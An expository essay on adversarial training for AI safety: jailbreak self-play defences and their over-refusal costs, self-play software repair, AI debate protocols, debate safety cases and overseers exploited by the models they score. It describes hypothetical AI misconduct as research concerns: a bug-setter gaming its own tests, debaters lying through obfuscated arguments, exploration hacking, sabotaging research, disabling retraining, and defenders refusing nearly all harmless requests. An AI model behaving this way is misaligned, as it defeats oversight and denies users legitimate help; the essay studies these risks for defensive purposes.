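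Both papers' adaptive tests are useful, but they mostly use general-purpose attack methods with fixed budgets. A harder test would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it, with more computation and fewer restrictions. KataGo's defences failed when researchers tested them this way.

### Safe because it refuses

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so it is perfect if the designer cares only about the worst case. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both include harmless requests in training to penalize indiscriminate refusal.

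The difficulty is that the same words can come from a student or a criminal. Suppose that a request has probability $q$ of being harmful, that answering a harmful request costs $H$ points, and that refusing a harmless one costs 1 point. Refusing is better when

$$qH > 1-q, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{1}{1+H}.$$

In the Self-RedTeam table, the wrong choice scores 4 points less than the right one on a harmful request and 2 points less on a harmless one, so $H$ is 2 and the defender should refuse when $q$ is above one third. If a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to one in 1,000, and the defender may refuse 999 innocent people for every attacker. A designer who considers only the worst case would have the defender refuse whenever $q$ is above zero.

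Some defences have come close to this extreme. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal calculations. It nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of harmless questions that the model answered in a test called XSTest fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, or one question out of 250. Paulus and colleagues tested a released version of the slightly older Llama 3 that had been trained with the same method. It answered 62% of harmless questions, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how developers apply the method.

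Attack success rates can be misleading on their own. On Llama, a version of AdvGame that used separate scores instead of comparisons reduced DAN's success rate to 0.3% and GCG's to 9.4%, far lower than the main version did. But the resulting model answered only 45.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7.

The main version of AdvGame also made Llama refuse more harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, but Llama's answer rate on harmless WildJailbreak requests fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. These requests are written to look like jailbreaks, so the loss in ordinary use would be smaller, and on XSTest the model answered slightly more questions than before. Paulus and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's attacker, which they think was too weak to write varied harmless requests that looked dangerous. If so,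 a better attacker could reduce needless refusals as well as harmful answers, because the defender would get more practice telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

### When the task-setter can always win

Self-play can also teach a language model to repair software. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model both put bugs into real programs and fix them. The bug-setter also writes a script that checks the repair with the program's tests. The solver earns 1 point if all the tests pass and loses 1 otherwise. Let $s$ be the share of eight attempts that succeed. A valid bug earns the setter

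$$1-1.8s \quad \text{if } 0<s<1,$$

and −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This rewards bugs that are hard but not impossible.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the setter's expected reward is

$$1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8.$$

The last term penalizes the chance that all eight attempts fail. The reward is highest when $p$ is about 0.26, close to the roughly 0.2 that Wei and colleagues read from their graph.

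A sufficiently capable setter could reach this success rate without teaching the solver anything. If it controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the right probability, regardless of the repair. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for the setter however the solver plays. Banning random tests might not help, because the setter could calculate a seemingly random result from the text of each attempted repair. If the tests are fixed, the setter could put a random fault in the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the fault. This strategy is not strictly dominant, because the solver could still make the program worse, though it has no reason to.

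A setter with less freedom could concentrate on one narrow skill. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the setter can keep lengthening the numbers until the solver's success rate reaches the target. The solver might get better at multiplication but would learn little else.

Wei and colleagues conclude that designers should not want to optimise this kind of self-play fully, though they might in Go or chess. Making the game zero-sum would not solve the problem, because the setter's best strategy would then be to create bugs that nobody could fix. An attacker in the jailbreak game can't make the task impossible in this way, because the defender always has a safe reply.

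Wei and colleagues describe these strategies as theoretical possibilities, and in practice the training worked well. After 150 training steps, the model had gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. It stayed ahead of a model trained on problems and tests that humans had prepared. To keep the setter useful, they recommend basing its bugs on large and varied collections of real code and keeping it close to its original instructions.

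They also tried rewarding the setter only for producing valid bugs, regardless of how often the solver fixed them. This made almost no difference to the solver's progress. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well than continuing to create new ones. The solver evidently benefited from fresh problems, even when the setter had no incentive to make them difficult.

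## AI debate: when a low average error rate is enough

The games in the previous section need a judge or a set of tests that can tell a good result from a bad one. Debate is a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question. A human decides which copy was more truthful and useful, and the model learns from the result by self-play.

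AI debate relies on a judge being able to settle a narrow dispute even when the whole question is too hard. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program, which one debater writes and the other criticises. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value, the author traces through the function to defend it, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the program uses, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the change.

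Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check answers to problems in NP, which have short proofs. By hearing a debate between optimal players, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with moderate memory, however long it takes. In a first experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

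### When training stops short of equilibrium

The safety claim for debate is that telling the truth is the best policy at equilibrium. When each debater plays the best reply to the other, a false answer loses because the opponent exposes the flaw. The developer doesn't care which copy of the model wins, and wants an equilibrium only because the answers there should be true.

Training reaches an approximate equilibrium at best. Suppose that a false answer costs a debater an average of $\Delta$ points compared with a true one, and that the debater gives false answers to a share $\varepsilon$ of questions. It could then gain $\varepsilon\Delta$ by always telling the truth. If neither debater can gain more than $\alpha$ by changing its policy, then

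$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\alpha}{\Delta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, at most 2% of answers are false. With $\Delta = 0.001$, the bound is 1,000%, so it doesn't limit the share of false answers. Even a low bound doesn't identify which answers are false, and they could be the ones that matter most.

A developer can't easily measure $\alpha$ either, because that requires finding a best response. If neither copy ever tries the argument that would expose a lie, training doesn't penalize the lie and looks finished. KataGo's copies similarly never learned about rings.

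Experiments on whether debate helps a judge have had mixed results. In many of them, the debaters can read a short story that the judge can't. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained language models by self-play to win debates of this kind, and the judge's accuracy improved (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). But according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the benefit has not so far carried over to tests where the debaters know little or nothing that the judge doesn't. This gap is serious because a superhuman model's advantage over its judge would come largely from skill, not from access to a hidden text.

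### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. When they don't, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

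The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it has to guess. If it picks the wrong interval, the dishonest debater is right about that interval and wins. Such obfuscated arguments came up unplanned in earlier experiments on debate.

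Training for longer would not solve this problem. If no feasible reply can expose the lie, lying may be part of an equilibrium between debaters with realistic limits, so the game has to change.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a human could check. In the programming example, the author would have to document why every piece of the code works.

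### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the efficient method of following one branch of the argument, but no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. It gives the debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
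3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains points if these show that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses points if they show the opposite.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, with more points at stake each round.
5. In the last round, a human judges the claim that remains, and the score depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the verdict.

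Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says that 90% is too low for one subclaim and a human checks it, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument by giving well-calibrated probabilities.

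This makes an honest prover's task harder, because an estimator could reject a true conclusion by assigning a small probability of error to every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has $\rho = 10$, since a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong. But if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has $\rho = 4$, however many studies there are. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than long chains of proof.

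The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate and $c$ the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it earns, on nearly every question,

$$\text{at least } \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

against any estimator. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to

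$$\text{at most } \frac{c+\varepsilon}{\rho^{d+1}},$$

where the designer can make $\varepsilon$ smaller by giving the estimator more computation. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that at an approximate equilibrium in which the prover commits to a policy and the estimator then finds its best response, the prover answers more than a share $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly.

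The second bound holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. The protocol needs stability to accept true answers, so without it the designer loses useful answers but keeps the protection against false ones.

The prover in effect pursues the worst-case objective, since it chooses the policy that does best against the most damaging estimator. But the resulting guarantee holds only on average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the judge reaches the right verdict on every question. A model could satisfy the theorem and still be wrong every time on one rare kind of question.

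They also describe the estimator's computation as comparable to the prover's, which is generous. With $q$ subclaims a round and questions of length $n$, their bound on the number of steps, each of which may run the prover's model, is of order

$$q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2\,\frac{\rho^{2(d+1)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For three subclaims, a depth of four, $\rho = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 250 billion times the length of the question, ignoring constants. Trained estimators may need far less, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

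The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an earlier preprint's definition of stability, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake. How well the protocol works with language models remains an open question.

### The premises of a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger they consider is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Their argument has four premises.

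The first premise is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game. Diminishing returns from further training can show that small changes to the model no longer help, but not that it has found the best arguments. The researchers worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a model might never use a counterargument that would expose its own lies.

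They want evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards in this way, but admit that nobody knows how to get it. One suggestion is to freeze the prover, keep training the estimator and see whether the prover's reward falls. The estimator would then be acting as a trained exploiter, so a failure to lower the reward would again be weak evidence. It would be even weaker if the estimator came from the same model and was also passing up rewards.

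The second premise is that a model at equilibrium rarely gives false answers. To support it, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that explores every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of each branch. A debate follows only one branch, just as a game of Go follows one line of play, but it should reach the same answer as the full process if both sides debate well. Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep obfuscated arguments from making the two answers differ.

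The judges must also be free of large systematic errors. Random mistakes average out during training, but a debater can learn to rely on a bias that all the judges share. A prover might also use a word in different senses in successive subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the change. Some true conclusions, such as a researcher's hunch about which experiment is promising, may be hard to defend step by step.

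The third premise is that the error rate stays low once the model is in use. A good record in training isn't enough to ensure this, as new jailbreaks against Liu and colleagues' defender showed. The developers would therefore hold a debate about every answer and action, and retrain the model on the results at regular intervals.

The fourth premise is that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. The model works in a closed datacentre for about 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and is then reset. A checking version of the model holds several debates about the paper, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, $Z$, and that the model uses each of its errors as harmfully as possible.

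Whether a low error rate is then enough depends on how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each of 1,000 runs, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and $Z$ is 5. If the errors fall at random, about four runs will contain five or more. But a model that chose when to misbehave could make the same 1,000 errors in only 200 runs, five in each. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop runs from coordinating, but copies of one model might make the same choices without communicating. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run, not just on average.

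Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a finished system, whereas older safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues' debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because they plan the training and the conditions of use together.

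### Low stakes and high stakes

The fourth premise comes from a distinction Paul Christiano drew in 2021 between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions cannot do much harm, so only the model's average behaviour over a long period matters. In a high-stakes setting, a single error may be catastrophic.

Let $h$ be the most harm one decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions the model makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano argues that if the reward is perfect, retraining should keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to the order of $hk\sqrt{T}$. The model may do badly for a while on each new kind of input, but it then learns from its mistakes. This bound has been proved only for simpler kinds of model, though he expects neural networks to behave similarly.

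Debate doesn't provide a perfect reward. If it leaves a share $\varepsilon'$ of answers wrong, Buhl and colleagues' bound becomes

$$O\big(hk\sqrt{T} + h\varepsilon' T\big).$$

Per decision, the first term shrinks as $T$ grows, but the second stays at $h\varepsilon'$. If an error can cost at most $100 and the error rate is 0.1%, the lasting cost is up to 10 cents a decision. A business could easily accept that, but the formula is not reassuring if one error can destroy the business.

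An AI system can do harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people didn't understand the steps and kept rewarding them, the system could still do enormous damage. Developers can therefore rely on average performance only if their reward reflects what they want.

He argues for optimising worst-case performance in the settings that this leaves out. Retraining works only if there is a later chance to learn, and a model's first serious error might be to disable the retraining or seize resources that people can't recover. Such an error could be extremely rare in training and still be decisive. Developers then need assurance that the model will never fail that badly, even on inputs unlike those it has seen. This requirement is weaker than good performance on every input, since the model may give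 many poor answers as long as none is catastrophic.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't work in high-stakes settings. They suggest holding debates about several candidate actions before the model takes one, and looking for the unusual contexts in which the model would behave differently. Neither idea has a guarantee yet.

### Reasons for planning for the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks people often confuse different reasons for assuming the worst. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, he gives the example of ten people who review the plans of a misaligned AI. Even if very few possible plans would be both disastrous and able to get past the reviewers, the AI will look for one. When an AI is optimising against its reviewers, the risk depends on whether it can find such a plan, not on how common such plans are.

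Training a model can also be dangerous if most of the models it could produce are misaligned. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, doesn't specifically search for dangerous models, so if half of the models it might find are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about half. This risk depends on the frequency of bad outcomes, and Shlegeris says he had mixed up the two arguments himself.

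Other reasons concern how researchers should spend their time. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. A researcher who expects things to go well may still study worse scenarios, because extra work could make more difference there. Removing many small risks one by one can also be worthwhile. If 100 unrelated failures each have a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 9.5%.

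Commenters on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* disagree about how widely this approach applies in machine learning. One argues that worst-case assumptions usually make a problem impossible, because no learning method predicts well in every conceivable world. Another replies that some worst-case goals are still reasonable, such as building a robot that never deliberately kills its owner. They disagree partly because they are considering different goals, and it may be feasible to rule out one kind of disaster even when it isn't feasible to perform well everywhere.

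### A model trained against its overseer

Training can put a debate judge under adversarial pressure even if nobody outside wants it to fail. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, considers a main model that learns from the scores of an overseer, which is often another model standing in for a human. Training rewards a high score whether or not the answer deserves it, so it tends to find the overseer's mistakes. This can happen without the main model intending to deceive anyone.

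The overseer's average accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterward. Suppose that all answers deserve the same score, and the overseer scores them all correctly except one, which it overrates by 1 point. The main model gives that answer one time in a million. If training includes a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for departing from the original model, as in Diplomacy, it multiplies the odds of the overrated answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the model ends up giving that answer 99.8% of the time, so the overseer is then wrong about almost all of the model's answers.

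FAR.AI's essay rates the risk of an exploited overseer as high for debate, though it calls its ratings subjective. A debater has a reason to point out its opponent's tricks, which gives the judge some protection. But both debaters are also learning to persuade the judge, and neither can win by exposing a trick if the judge doesn't understand the explanation.

Current models may already exploit their judges. Paulus and colleagues suspected this when their jailbreak defence did worse with a judge that scored answers one at a time. In another set of tests from 2026, the overseer included a lie detector, and undetected deception fell as the models grew, provided the detector's training data covered the kind of material used to train the models.

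### Limiting, correcting or tolerating the errors

One remedy is to optimise less. With $\lambda = 0.2$ in the example above, the model gives the overrated answer only about one time in 6,700. Developers can also take several answers from the original model and keep the one that scores highest. This stays close to the original model's behaviour unless they take a great many answers. The drawback is that the model learns less from the overseer. This may be acceptable when the original model already has the needed skill, but using debate to produce superhuman research may require a model that behaves very differently from the original.

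Developers can also retrain the overseer as they discover its mistakes. A commenter on the forum version of *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that this is enough for ordinary training with human feedback. The overseer only has to be right about the answers that the current model tends to give, and regular human feedback can keep it accurate on those. On this view, a weak overseer makes training slower and more expensive, but not unsafe.

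The essay's side of the exchange partly accepts this, but doubts that the amount of human correction will stay manageable. If people have to correct nearly every exploit separately, they might as well train the model directly and do without the overseer. Developers have also trained systems against known attacks for years without making them robust. The main question is whether learning from one exploit makes an overseer harder to fool in general.

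FAR.AI's researchers suggest returning the main model to an earlier version after each correction and training it again with the improved overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid being fooled twice by the same trick, rather than resist every trick the first time. If the retrained model behaves very differently from the previous one, that may also reveal an exploit. Either form of retraining still depends on someone recognising the mistake, which is hardest on the questions that debate is meant for.

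The essay favors designing training that can tolerate an imperfect overseer. In 2023 it estimated only a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust before AI transforms the economy, and a 35% chance that they never would. In its example, a self-driving car's overseer awards 1 point for reaching the destination, deducts 10 for a crash, and mistakenly awards 3 for circling the block when someone has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker can use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but can't make the overseer reward a crash.

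This overseer is exploitable, but it errs only in low-stakes decisions. For high-stakes settings, a commenter says that an overseer could screen each action before the model took it, provided the overseer never gave a decent score to a very bad action. It could misjudge ordinary answers as often as the developers could tolerate, but its scores for catastrophic actions would have to stay low even if the model had learned to look for exceptions.
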